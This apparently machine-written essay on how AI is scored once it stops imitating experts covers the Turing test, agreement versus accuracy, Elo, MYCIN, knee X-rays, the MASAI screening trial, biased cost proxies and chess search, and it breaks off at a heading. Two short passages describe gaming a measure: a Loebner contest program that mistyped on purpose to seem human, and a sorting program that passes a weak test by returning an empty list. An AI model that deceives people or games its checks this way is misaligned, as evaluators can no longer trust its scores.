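# When AI stops imitating human experts: how success is judged afterwards

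## Copying an expert, and the ways to score a machine

Imitation learning trains a computer system to produce the output that a human expert produced in the same situation. Designers of medical programs, chess programs, computer tutors and language models all began with some version of this aim, whether they wrote the expert's rules by hand or fitted a program to recorded examples. Several of these fields later dropped that aim. Computer tutoring researchers stopped trying to emulate human tutors, and DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned without any human games.

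Copying an expert also let engineers score a program by comparing it with the expert and counting any difference as a mistake. This stops working once the aim is to do better than the expert, because an improvement also shows up as a difference. Engineers then need something else to score the program against.

### Turing's imitation game and the comparison with flight

The best-known proposal for scoring a machine by its resemblance to a person comes from Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a party game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and has to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

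In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the player is asked to add 34957 to 70764, waits about 30 seconds, and answers 105621. The correct sum is 105721, but a slow, wrong answer does no harm in a game that scores resemblance to a person, and may well help. Turing recognized that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He called this objection "a very strong one" and replied that it need not trouble us if some machine can play the game well anyway. That reply applies only to machines that pass, so it offers no way to score one that thinks well but fails.

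In 1995 Hayes and Ford, in *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, argued that AI researchers should give up the test as a goal. They objected partly to its experimental design, since the result depends on how shrewd the judge is and the test cannot measure progress short of complete success. They also described the Loebner competition, a contest modelled on Turing's test, where the winning program was programmed to mistype a word sometimes, then backspace and correct it at human typing speed. Some judges in the same competition took a human for a machine because she wrote long, well-informed paragraphs.

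Their alternative came from the history of flight. Early builders fitted beaks and feathers to their machines, which made sense when nobody knew which parts of a bird mattered. Progress came when engineers set functional goals. The Wright brothers treated power-to-weight ratio, lift, lateral stability, and pitch and yaw control as separate problems and solved them one at a time with devices that no bird has. Ford (2019) returned to the comparison in a later talk and blamed Turing's test for misdirecting AI much as a concern with feathers had misdirected early aviation.

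The comparison has limits, and Hayes and Ford conceded some of them, doubting that an airplane would ever land on a branch. The roboticist Rodney Brooks gives this limit more weight, pointing out that jet aircraft go faster and further than birds, but nobody can fly up from the ground and perch in a tall tree. "A little more bird would not be all bad," he writes. Engineers can measure lift without reference to a bird, but whoever chooses lift as the goal also chooses which of the bird's abilities will not be scored.

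A proxy is something people measure in place of the real goal because it is easier to measure. Resemblance to a person in conversation is a proxy for intelligence. *Transcendence* (Kaas, 2023) treats the Turing test as a case of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. The program that mistyped on purpose to seem human is an example of Goodhart's law.

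### Two training aims

Imitation learning and its main rival differ in the quantity that training pushes up. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, sets out the simplest form of imitation, which engineers call behavioural cloning. An expert performs the task, and a recorder stores each situation s together with the action a that the expert took. The learner is a policy π, a function with adjustable numbers θ that assigns a probability to every possible action in a given situation. Training looks for the θ that makes the expert's recorded actions as probable as possible:

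maximise over θ: Σ ln π(aᵢ | sᵢ, θ)

The sum runs over all the recorded pairs. Taking logarithms turns a product of probabilities into a sum without changing which θ is best. The penalty is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11, if the policy gives the expert's action a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if the probability is 0.1.

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward instead of by copying examples. The learner acts, receives rewards r, and shifts towards behaviour that brings in more of them. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the quantity to maximise as the expected sum of future rewards:

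maximise over θ: E[r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …]

Only the first formula includes the expert's action. Imitation learning therefore heavily penalises a move that no expert would make, even if it is the best move available, whereas reinforcement learning penalises it only if it lowers the reward. But somebody has to supply that reward, and it may be a poor proxy for the intended goal. Inverse reinforcement learning, a mixed method, uses demonstrations to infer what reward the expert seems to pursue, then trains a policy to maximise it.

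Behavioural cloning assumes that the expert acts optimally. But human demonstrators overshoot turns and hesitate, as Santana points out, and a faithful copy does the same. Small mistakes in copying also build up, because one mistake takes the learner into a situation the expert never visited, where it has no example to follow and is more likely to make another.

A model that copies experts can outperform them. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) cites Goldberg's 1970 finding that a simple statistical model fitted to experts' predictions predicted new cases better than the experts themselves. The model probably did better because it kept the experts' general rule without their day-to-day inconsistency. It has no comparable way to avoid a mistake that the experts make every time.

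### Five kinds of score

Evaluators who stop judging a machine by how closely it resembles an expert can choose from several other measures, and most disputes about whether a machine has succeeded depend on which measure they chose.

| Score | What it counts | What evaluators need |
|---|---|---|
| Expert agreement | How often the system's output matches an expert's | Recorded expert answers to the same cases |
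| Expert approval | How experts rate the output, whether or not they would have produced it | Experts with the time and competence to judge |
| Contest result | Wins in direct competition, or a rating computed from them | Opponents, and rules that settle who won |
| Outcome measure | What happens in the world, such as what a student learns or whether a protein binds | A way to observe the result, time, and usually a comparison group |
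| Formal check | Whether the output passes a mechanical test of correctness, such as a proof checker or a program's test suite | An exact statement of what counts as correct |

Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* that every evaluation contains an incomplete theory of what matters. Each of the five scoring methods can mislead in a different way.

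### Expert agreement and the 77% example

Suppose an expert answers yes-or-no questions and is right 80% of the time. A perfect copy gives the expert's answer every time, so it scores 100% on agreement and is right 80% of the time. Another machine is right 95% of the time, and its errors fall independently of the expert's. It matches the expert when both are right, and also when both are wrong, since a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer:

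0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.76 + 0.01 = 0.77

The better machine agrees with the expert on only 77% of questions, so an evaluator who ranked by agreement would choose the copy. Even a machine that made no errors would reach just 80%, because it would differ from the expert on every question the expert got wrong. The result does not depend on the machine's errors being independent of the expert's. Agreement would be 85% if all of the 95% machine's errors fell on questions the expert also missed, and 75% if none did.

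Xu and colleagues observe that many benchmarks confuse agreement with accuracy because their designers treat human labels as the truth. They prove that agreement is a lower bound on accuracy if, where the human label is wrong, the machine is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. The 95% accurate machine meets this condition, and its 77% agreement with the expert understates its accuracy. The perfect copy fails the condition because it is wrong whenever the expert is, and its 100% agreement overstates its 80% accuracy. Nobody can tell from the agreement score alone whether it understates or overstates a machine's accuracy.

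Labels from several experts can show whether a model is more accurate than the average expert. Xu and colleagues show that annotators' average accuracy is at most the square root of their average agreement with each other, provided that one annotator being right does not make another less likely to be right. In a large group of annotators who are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, any two agree on 68% of items, and the square root of 0.68 is about 0.82. A model that matches the group's majority vote on clearly more than 82% of items has therefore beaten the average annotator. By this method, some models for classifying sentiment and for judging whether one sentence follows from another had passed human level by 2021. The argument fails if a model has learned mistakes the whole group shares, because it then behaves like the copy.

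Sometimes the experts barely agree at all. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement with chance removed:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement between labellers, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a non-expert and a professional annotation team independently labelled the same 90 items and reached a kappa of 0.17. Two leading language models from different companies reached 0.60 with each other. On such a task, a low score against either set of human labels would prove little about a model. The models' higher agreement with each other also doesn't make their labels correct.

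Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, applied kappa to the pattern of right and wrong answers to find out whether two observers get the same items wrong. They call this error consistency. Their formula for chance agreement, p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), gives the 77% above, so the 95% machine's error consistency with the expert would be exactly zero. On two of their image tests, the image-recognition networks of the time had close to zero error consistency with people.

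Newer models are far more accurate, but most of them still do not make the same errors as people. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) gave 45 models 80 silhouettes to recognise. Thirty-four were more accurate than the human observers, and only four of those were as consistent with the humans as the humans were with one another. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that error consistency cannot be high when two observers differ widely in accuracy; for the 80% expert and the 95% machine, it cannot exceed about 0.35. Athreya and Malladi therefore go too far in holding that accuracy leaves error consistency free to vary, and some of the shortfall among the more accurate models may be due to the difference in accuracy alone. For some purposes, error consistency still measures the real goal. A designer who wants a model to stand in for human readers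 of a chart, for example, needs one that misreads the chart where they would.

### Expert approval

Approval avoids one fault of agreement, because an expert can accept an answer that he or she would not have given. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) used approval for this reason. Its researchers had language models tag health queries along 16 dimensions. Two models agreed well, with a kappa of 0.77, but this established only reliability, since they could both have been wrong. The researchers then asked two physicians whether the tags were reasonable, rather than having them produce a reference set, because they wanted to know whether specialists found the tags clinically sensible and expected human coders to tire and drift over such a long set of rules.

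Expert review is limited by what the expert can recognize. A reviewer may approve a fluent answer because they don't know enough to spot its error, or reject a correct one because it looks strange. Hayes and Ford complained that the result of Turing's test depends on the judge, and the same problem applies here.

### Contest results and the Elo formula

In a game the rules settle who won, and no expert has to approve of the moves. Chess federations turn results into an Elo rating, a number that predicts the expected score between two players. If one player's rating exceeds the other's by D points, FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system* gives the stronger player's expected score, to a close approximation, as

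E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A player with a 200-point lead has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)), or 0.76, the same figure as in the official table of FIDE, the international chess federation (2023). After each game, the player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K is 10 for players who have reached 2400. Such a player gains 2.4 points for beating an opponent rated 200 points lower and loses 7.6 points if the opponent wins.

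Because a draw counts as half a point, an expected score of 0.76 could mean 76 wins and 24 losses in a hundred games, or 52 wins and 48 draws. The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every player's rating would change no prediction. A rating therefore describes a player's standing among the opponents it has met, and may not hold against a new kind of opponent. Fixed exams stop separating the best systems once scores near the maximum, whereas contests can keep separating them by adding stronger opponents. Contests can still be manipulated, however. Lotfi and colleagues cite evidence that undisclosed private testing gave a handful of AI companies an advantage on public leaderboards.

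### Outcome measures and effect size

Where there is no opponent, evaluators can compare what happens with the machine and without it. An effect size puts the difference on a common scale. The review protocol *Participation, inclusion, transparency and accountability (PITA) to improve public services* defines it as the difference between the two groups' means, divided by the pooled standard deviation, which is a measure of how widely individual results spread:

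d = (mean of treated group − mean of comparison group) / standard deviation

If students with a computer tutor average 75 on a test, students without one average 70, and the standard deviation is 10, then the effect size d is 0.5. By a common convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

The same five marks would give an effect size of 1.0 in a class whose results had a standard deviation of 5, so a modest gain can look large in a uniform group. The choice of comparison matters more. *Effects of movement behaviors on preschoolers' cognition*, a review of controlled trials, computes d from the same children's scores before and after a programme. Such a figure includes any gains the children would have made just by growing older, yet it has the same name and labels of small, medium and large. The outcome is often a proxy too, such as a test next week used to estimate what a student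 will remember next year.

Evaluators must also decide whether to score the machine alone or together with a person. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* argues that scoring a machine alone on human tasks favours systems that replace people. The lab proposes scoring the person and the machine together, then comparing that score with those of each working alone.

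### Formal checks

A formal check doesn't require an expert judge or a wait for results. A proof checker confirms that each step of a proof follows from the rules, and a test suite runs a program and compares its output with the required output. Neither check depends on whether a human would have written the proof or program that way.

The expertise now goes into stating the task, and the errors occur there too. If a test checks only that the numbers in a sorting program's output never decrease, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. Similarly, a proof checker can certify a flawless proof of a theorem that someone wrote down wrongly.

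## Medical programs: from agreement with doctors to patient outcomes

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of predicting something about a person. In clinical prediction, an expert reviews the information and forms a judgement. In statistical prediction, a clerk or computer applies a fixed formula to the information, with weights that come from earlier cases with known results. One typical task, according to *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, was to use test scores, grades and letters of recommendation to predict how professors would rate new PhD graduates.

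Meehl found about 20 studies that made this comparison, and in every one the formula did at least as well as the expert. Many of the formulas were not the best possible, and in several studies the experts had information that the formula lacked. Later research gave similar results. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes a later preface in which Meehl cites a review of 136 studies. The experts did better than the formula in no more than 5 percent of them.

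These studies scored both experts and formulas against what happened, so a formula got no credit for agreeing with an expert. But a statistical formula needs records of how earlier cases turned out, and often nobody has them.

### A formula fitted to the clinician

Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, gives the example of a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who judges callers' risk but only occasionally learns what became of them. Goldberg wanted to know whether anyone could improve on such a psychologist's predictions without collecting outcomes. He proposed fitting a formula to the psychologist's own judgements and using it instead.

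To test this, Goldberg needed a task where the answers were known. Meehl had earlier asked 29 clinical psychologists to rate 861 psychiatric patients on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. The psychologists saw only each patient's scores on the 11 scales of the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weights b that brought this sum as close as possible to that psychologist's ratings:

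predicted rating = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₁x₁₁ + a constant

Here x₁ to x₁₁ are a patient's questionnaire scores. The fitting did not use the patients' actual diagnoses (psychosis or neurosis), so this is a very simple form of imitation learning.

Goldberg then measured how well the ratings and the formulas each correlated with the diagnoses, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Of the 29 formulas, 25 did better than the psychologist they were modeled on. The advantage mostly held for new patients. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest, they did better than the psychologists in 72% of the comparisons. The gains were small, with an average correlation of 0.28 for the psychologists and 0.31 for the formulas.

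An equation from earlier research on judgement shows where the gain comes from:

psychologist's accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

formula's accuracy = G × Rₑ

- G is the match between the psychologist's rule and the best possible linear rule (0.68 on average).
- Rₑ is how well that best rule predicts the diagnosis (0.46).
- Rₛ is how closely the psychologist's ratings follow his or her own rule (0.77).
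- C is how far the psychologist's departures from the rule point in the right direction (0.08).

The formula's accuracy is 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. The average psychologist follows the same rule imperfectly, which multiplies that figure by 0.77 and lowers it by about 0.07, to 0.24. The second term adds back about 0.05 for departures from the rule that reflected real insight. The total is 0.29, close to the measured 0.28; the match is not exact because the inputs are averages over 29 people. On balance, departing from the rule made the average psychologist slightly less accurate. Goldberg lists boredom, tiredness and distraction among the causes of inconsistency, and none of these affect a formula.

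Pooling the psychologists' ratings also supports this explanation. The average of all 29 ratings scored 0.35, better than the typical psychologist or the typical formula, because one person's random errors tend to cancel another's. Since averaging had already removed most of the random error, fitting a formula to the pooled ratings did not help, and the score fell slightly to 0.33.

Copying the psychologists removed their inconsistency but could not correct the rule they followed. A linear formula fitted directly to the diagnoses reached 0.46, so most of the gap between the average psychologist and the best linear rule remained. Even the 0.46 depends on human judgement, because clinicians made the diagnoses.

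### MYCIN and its judges

The Stanford researchers who built MYCIN in the 1970s copied experts by writing specialists' knowledge of infectious disease into the program as several hundred if–then rules, rather than by inferring weights from past judgements. Each rule linked findings about a patient to a conclusion, such as how likely a particular organism was to be the cause. A physician answered the program's questions, and the program applied the rules that fitted the answers and recommended drugs. It could also explain its recommendations. For the part that chose the drugs, the team decided against purely mathematical methods because they wanted judgements that physicians could supply and would find familiar.

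The rules let MYCIN recommend treatment before the laboratory had identified an organism. In one test case, the patient's age and spinal fluid results were enough for it to recommend treating meningococcal meningitis, even if the doctor had overlooked the characteristic rash.

An early evaluation of MYCIN, on blood infections, gave encouraging but unclear results. The judges knew which recommendations came from the program, and the specialists disagreed about the best treatment. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, designed a new test to address both problems. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records, including at least one viral, one bacterial, one fungal and one tuberculous case. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed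 treatment from the same written summaries. The treatments the patients had actually received formed a tenth set of prescriptions.

The judges were eight specialists from other institutions who had all published on treating meningitis. For each case, they wrote their own recommendation, then rated the ten prescriptions as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. Yu and colleagues counted the first two ratings as acceptable. The prescriptions came in random order and a standard format, and no judge knew that one prescriber was a computer program.

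| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to most judges, out of 10 | Cases where treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
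| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored highest, and the five faculty specialists averaged 55.5%. Its lead over the best specialist was only two ratings out of 80, which is too small to rank it higher, especially with only ten cases. The result supports the conclusion that MYCIN prescribed about as well as Stanford's specialists.

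MYCIN's 65% is meaningful only in comparison with the human prescribers' scores, because nobody could have satisfied all eight judges. It is not the share of questions MYCIN got right. In the meningococcal case, MYCIN prescribed penicillin, and so did four of the judges. The other four wanted a second drug as well and marked penicillin alone as unacceptable. If MYCIN had been scored on agreement with a single expert, it would have received full marks or none in that case, depending on which judge was used. Yu and colleagues expected more consensus on routine cases, but those cases would also have been less useful for distinguishing good prescribers from poor ones.

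They also checked whether each treatment would have worked against the organism that doctors eventually identified, a standard that did not depend on the judges' opinions. MYCIN passed in all ten cases, as did three of the faculty and the patients' own doctors. But a doctor can pass this test by prescribing several powerful drugs at once. The patients' doctors gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those one drug or none would have been enough. Only the judges could mark a prescription down for this excess. Neither standard measured whether patients recovered, and Yu and colleagues left open how MYCIN would affect patient care.

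### X-rays labelled by patients

Programs that read medical images learn from examples, and engineers commonly use a radiologist's reading as the correct answer for each image. If radiologists never record some feature of an X-ray, that feature does not affect those answers, and the program is unlikely to learn to use it. The program can become more consistent than the experts it learned from, as Goldberg's formulas did, but it will tend to miss any finding that all of those experts miss.

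Knee arthritis is an example of the harm this can do. Radiologists grade its severity from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than white patients with the same grade. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for instance from stress, or from damage inside the knee that the scale does not measure.

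A team from Stanford, Harvard, Chicago, Berkeley and Microsoft Research tested the second explanation in 2021. They trained a neural network to predict from a knee X-ray how much pain the patient reported in that knee. Life stress does not appear on an X-ray, so if the network's predictions account for more of the additional pain than the radiologists' grades do, the image must contain information that the grades leave out. The team trained and tuned the network on 2,877 patients and tested it on 1,295 others. They still made some use of the experts' labels. To steer the network towards medically meaningful parts of the image, they also trained it to predict the radiologists' grades and 18 other standard features.

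Among the test patients, Black patients' pain scores were on average 10.6 points worse than other patients' on a 100-point scale. The difference fell by 9%, to 9.7 points, when the team compared patients with the same grade from a radiologist, and by 43%, to 6.1 points, when it compared patients for whom the network predicted the same pain. The network's predictions still helped to explain pain after the team accounted for race, income and education, so the network had not simply learned to recognise those characteristics.

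When the team sorted the network's predictions into five grades of the same sizes as the radiologists', the grades matched only 49% of the time. An evaluator who scored by expert agreement would have rejected the network. But when the team trained the same design to reproduce the radiologists' grades, it did so about as well as earlier specialised programs, so the low agreement was not due to a weak network.

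The choice of training patients mattered as well as the choice of label. Networks trained without Black patients reduced the racial difference in pain 2.3 times as much as the radiologists' grades did, while networks trained on equally large but diverse groups reduced it 4.9 times as much.

The practical benefit remains unproven. In a simulation, replacing the radiologists' severity grades with the network's raised the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for a knee replacement from 11% to 22%, but nobody tested whether surgery would have helped those patients. The network's grades explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the radiologists' grades, and the team could not tell which features of the knee the network was using.

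### A screening trial that waited two years

Breast screening has gone further than most of medicine in testing AI by patient outcomes, and it shows why such tests matter. The European guidance *ESR Essentials* reports that AI programs beat radiologists in reader studies, where both interpret a chosen set of mammograms. But on mammograms from consecutive women in real screening programmes, the AI did about as well as the original readers.

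The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, an AI program gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. According to Lund University, the program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The trial therefore compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it, and did not measure how well the AI performs alone.

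The early results counted the cancers found. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the interim figures for the first 80,033 women as 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference just short of statistical significance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives 6.4 and 5.0 for the later analysis and reports that radiologists had 44% less reading to do. But finding more cancers does not by itself show that women benefit, because some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and women gain nothing from having these found and treated.

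The trial's main measure was instead the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, January 2026) reports the final results. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. NE Herald's *Fewer hidden tumors?* gives the counts as 82 and 93.

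MASAI did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, although some accounts describe the lower count as a 12% reduction. The ratio between the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with a large reduction or a modest increase. The researchers had designed the trial to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the upper limit of 1.18 falls just inside that margin. The trial showed that radiologists can do much less reading without many more interval cancers.

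The trial did find a significant rise in sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught, from 73.8% to 80.5%. False alarms did not increase. Sensitivity depends partly on how many cancers screening finds, though, so harmless ones would raise it too. A rough calculation from the published rates shows how much this could matter:

with AI: 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%

without AI: 5.0 / (5.0 + 1.76) = 74.0%

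If AI had found the additional cancers but left the interval rate at 1.76, sensitivity would still have risen to 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.76), or 78.4%. About two thirds of the improvement comes from finding more cancers, and the value of finding them depends on how many would have become dangerous. Most were small, invasive tumours, which the European panel takes as a sign of real benefit. Interval cancers in the AI group also included fewer invasive tumours (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), but Gommers and colleagues present these figures only as descriptive. Deaths from breast cancer would be better evidence of benefit, but two years is too short to count them.

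Other recent work suggests that the cancers radiologists miss are also hard for AI. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (2025), Subelack, Morant and colleagues had radiologists re-read the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women who later developed interval cancers. In 82 cases (69%), the radiologists found no sign of cancer even in retrospect. If engineers used these readings as training labels, all 82 cases would be labeled healthy.

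A Norwegian study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, compared the version of the AI program used in MASAI with a newer one. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, the share barely changed, from 45.0% to 44.5%. The first comparison uses confirmed cancers, but only ones that radiologists had already caught, so a program can score well on it by finding what radiologists find. A hospital that bought the newer version because of the first result might see no improvement in detecting the cancers its radiologists miss.

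MASAI's results may also not hold elsewhere. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* notes that the trial took place in one country, with one AI program and fairly experienced radiologists, and recorded no data on ethnicity.

### When the outcome is a bad proxy

Two members of the knee team had already shown that training on outcomes can also go badly wrong. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that American health systems used to find the patients with the greatest health needs and offer them extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The developers had trained the program to predict the cost of each patient's care in the following year, because insurance records measure spending well and sicker patients usually cost more.

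The program predicted cost accurately for both Black and white patients. At the middle risk score, for example, Black patients later had average costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. An evaluator who checked only cost, the outcome the program was trained on, would have found almost nothing wrong.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared the same risk scores with patients' health records. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Blood pressure readings and blood tests also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score. Black patients generated $1,801 less in spending per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, for reasons that probably include poorer access to care and less trust in doctors. The software did not receive patients' race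 as an input, but it predicted lower spending for these Black patients and therefore ranked them as less in need. In a simulation that removed the difference in health at each score, the share of Black patients among those who automatically qualified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Doctors made many of the enrolment decisions after seeing the program's scores, but they did little to correct the program. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. The share would have been 18.3% if the health system had picked patients at random within each band of scores, and 26.9% if it had picked the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each band.

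Changing the training label worked better. The program's manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mix of health and cost. Black patients had more chronic conditions than white patients with the same score, and the new version reduced this gap by 84%. The new label is still a proxy for health, because records include a chronic condition only after a doctor diagnoses it, and patients with poor access to care may go undiagnosed.

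## Chess programs stop reasoning like masters, 1949–1997

A chess game produces a definite result within hours, so chess programmers never had to wait two years for one, as the breast screening researchers did. Many still began by copying how masters think, because a program could not examine every possible line of play and masters evidently played well without doing so. Some researchers also cared more about explaining human thought than about winning games.

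### Shannon's two designs

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, presented a plan for a chess program in March 1949 and published it as *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). In principle, a program could play perfectly by following every line of play to the end of the game and working backwards. But a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a 40-move game gives about 10¹²⁰. A machine that examined one line every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

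Shannon therefore proposed looking only a few moves ahead and estimating which side had the better position at that point. His sample formula gives a queen 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. It also subtracts half a point for each weak pawn and adds a tenth of a point for each available move. Much of this came from maxims that chess players already taught each other. The program then assumes that White will choose the move leading to the highest estimate and Black the move leading to the lowest, a procedure called minimax. If White has three moves, and Black's best replies leave them worth +1, −7 and −6, White plays the first.

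Shannon described two ways of deciding which moves to examine:

- A type A program searches every legal move to a fixed depth.
- A type B program searches only the moves that look worth exploring, and follows each line until the position is quiet enough to evaluate.

Shannon expected type A to be slow and weak. Looking three moves ahead for each side would require about a billion evaluations, which would take more than 16 minutes per move at one microsecond per evaluation. Stopping at a fixed depth could also produce absurd estimates. If the search ended just after White captured a queen, the formula would score White as a queen ahead even if Black was about to recapture.

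Shannon's evidence for type B came from Adriaan de Groot, a Dutch psychologist who had shown positions to masters and asked them to think aloud while choosing a move. In one experiment, the master considered 16 lines of play and only 44 positions in total. The lines ranged in length from one half-move (one move by one side) to nine. The master thus looked further ahead on some lines than the type A program would, with a tiny fraction of the work.

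Shannon preferred selective search for its efficiency, and he did not think programmers should design a strategy "in our own image". Computers were fast and accurate but poor at recognising patterns, so he expected them to rely more on calculation than people do.

### Chess as a theory of thought

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, of the RAND Corporation and the Carnegie Institute of Technology, had a different reason to favour selective search. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (1958), they wrote that a theory of problem solving should predict how well someone will do on a task, explain which mental processes are at work, and predict the incidental phenomena that accompany them. A program could serve as such a theory if it solved problems the way people do. A program that found a master's move by examining a billion positions would match the master's performance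 but not the mental processes behind it. The researchers were therefore aiming for resemblance to a person itself, rather than using it as a proxy for something else.

Their own chess program, finished in 1958, worked from goals such as keeping the king safe, maintaining the balance of pieces and controlling the centre. It considered only moves that served one of these goals, and chose one that was good enough instead of looking for the best. Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, describes it as the first program meant to imitate how grandmasters play.

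Simon also predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Hearst's *Man and machine* (1977) opens with this forecast, followed by the psychologist Earl Hunt's 1975 remark that chess programs were still "trivial opponents for master players".

Selective programs played poorly largely because they threw out good moves. Shannon had warned of this, noting that a move that leaves a piece open to capture looks like a mistake but is often very strong because the opponent cannot safely take the piece. The masters de Groot studied could consider few moves because they usually picked the right ones. Programmers could limit a program to a few moves much more easily than they could reproduce the masters' judgement in choosing them.

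### Alpha-beta pruning

Programmers also found a way, called alpha-beta pruning, to skip most of the positions in a full search without any risk of missing the best move. Marsland's *Computer Chess and Search* (1991) traces it to work in the 1950s by Newell, Shaw and Simon and by John McCarthy's group at MIT.

Suppose White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. The numbers below are the estimates for the resulting positions, where higher is better for White.

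| White's move | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Value of the move to White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| B | −2 | skipped | skipped | −2 at most |
| C | 6 | 1 | skipped | 1 at most |

1. The program evaluates all three replies to move A. Black would choose the one worth 3, so White can be sure of getting 3.
2. The first reply to move B is worth −2. Black's other replies might be even worse for White, but they cannot make B better than −2, because Black is free to choose this one. White already has 3 from move A, so the program drops B.
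3. The first reply to move C is worth 6, which leaves C in contention. The second is worth 1, so C cannot beat A either, and the program skips the third.

The program has evaluated six positions instead of nine and is certain to choose the same move as a full search. The 3 that White has secured is called alpha. Beta is the corresponding limit for Black, and it lets the program skip positions in the same way one level further down. In Marsland's example, Black already has a reply that limits White to 5. The program then finds that White could answer another reply with a move worth 6. Black would avoid that reply, so the program need not look at White's other answers to it.

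The saving depends on the order of the moves. Suppose the skipped replies were worth 0 and 4 for move B and 2 for move C. A program that examined B first, then C, then A would have had to evaluate all nine positions, because each move would have turned out better than the one before. The saving is greatest when the program happens to examine the best move first every time. With W moves in each position and a search D half-moves deep, the numbers of end positions are then:

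full search: W^D

best case with pruning: W^(D/2) + W^(D/2) − 1, for even D

Marsland puts the average number of legal moves at about 35, slightly higher than Shannon's figure. At six half-moves, a full search has 35⁶, or about 1.8 billion, end positions. A perfectly ordered search has 35³ + 35³ − 1 = 85,749, about 21,000 times fewer. With the same amount of work as the full search, it could reach a depth of about 11 half-moves.

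The best move isn't known in advance, but a program can first try captures or moves that worked well in similar positions. Programmers later reported searches at most 50% larger than the smallest possible. Pruning removed much of Shannon's objection to type A, because a program could now complete a full search in reasonable time without having to pick out the moves a master would consider.

### The Chess 4 series

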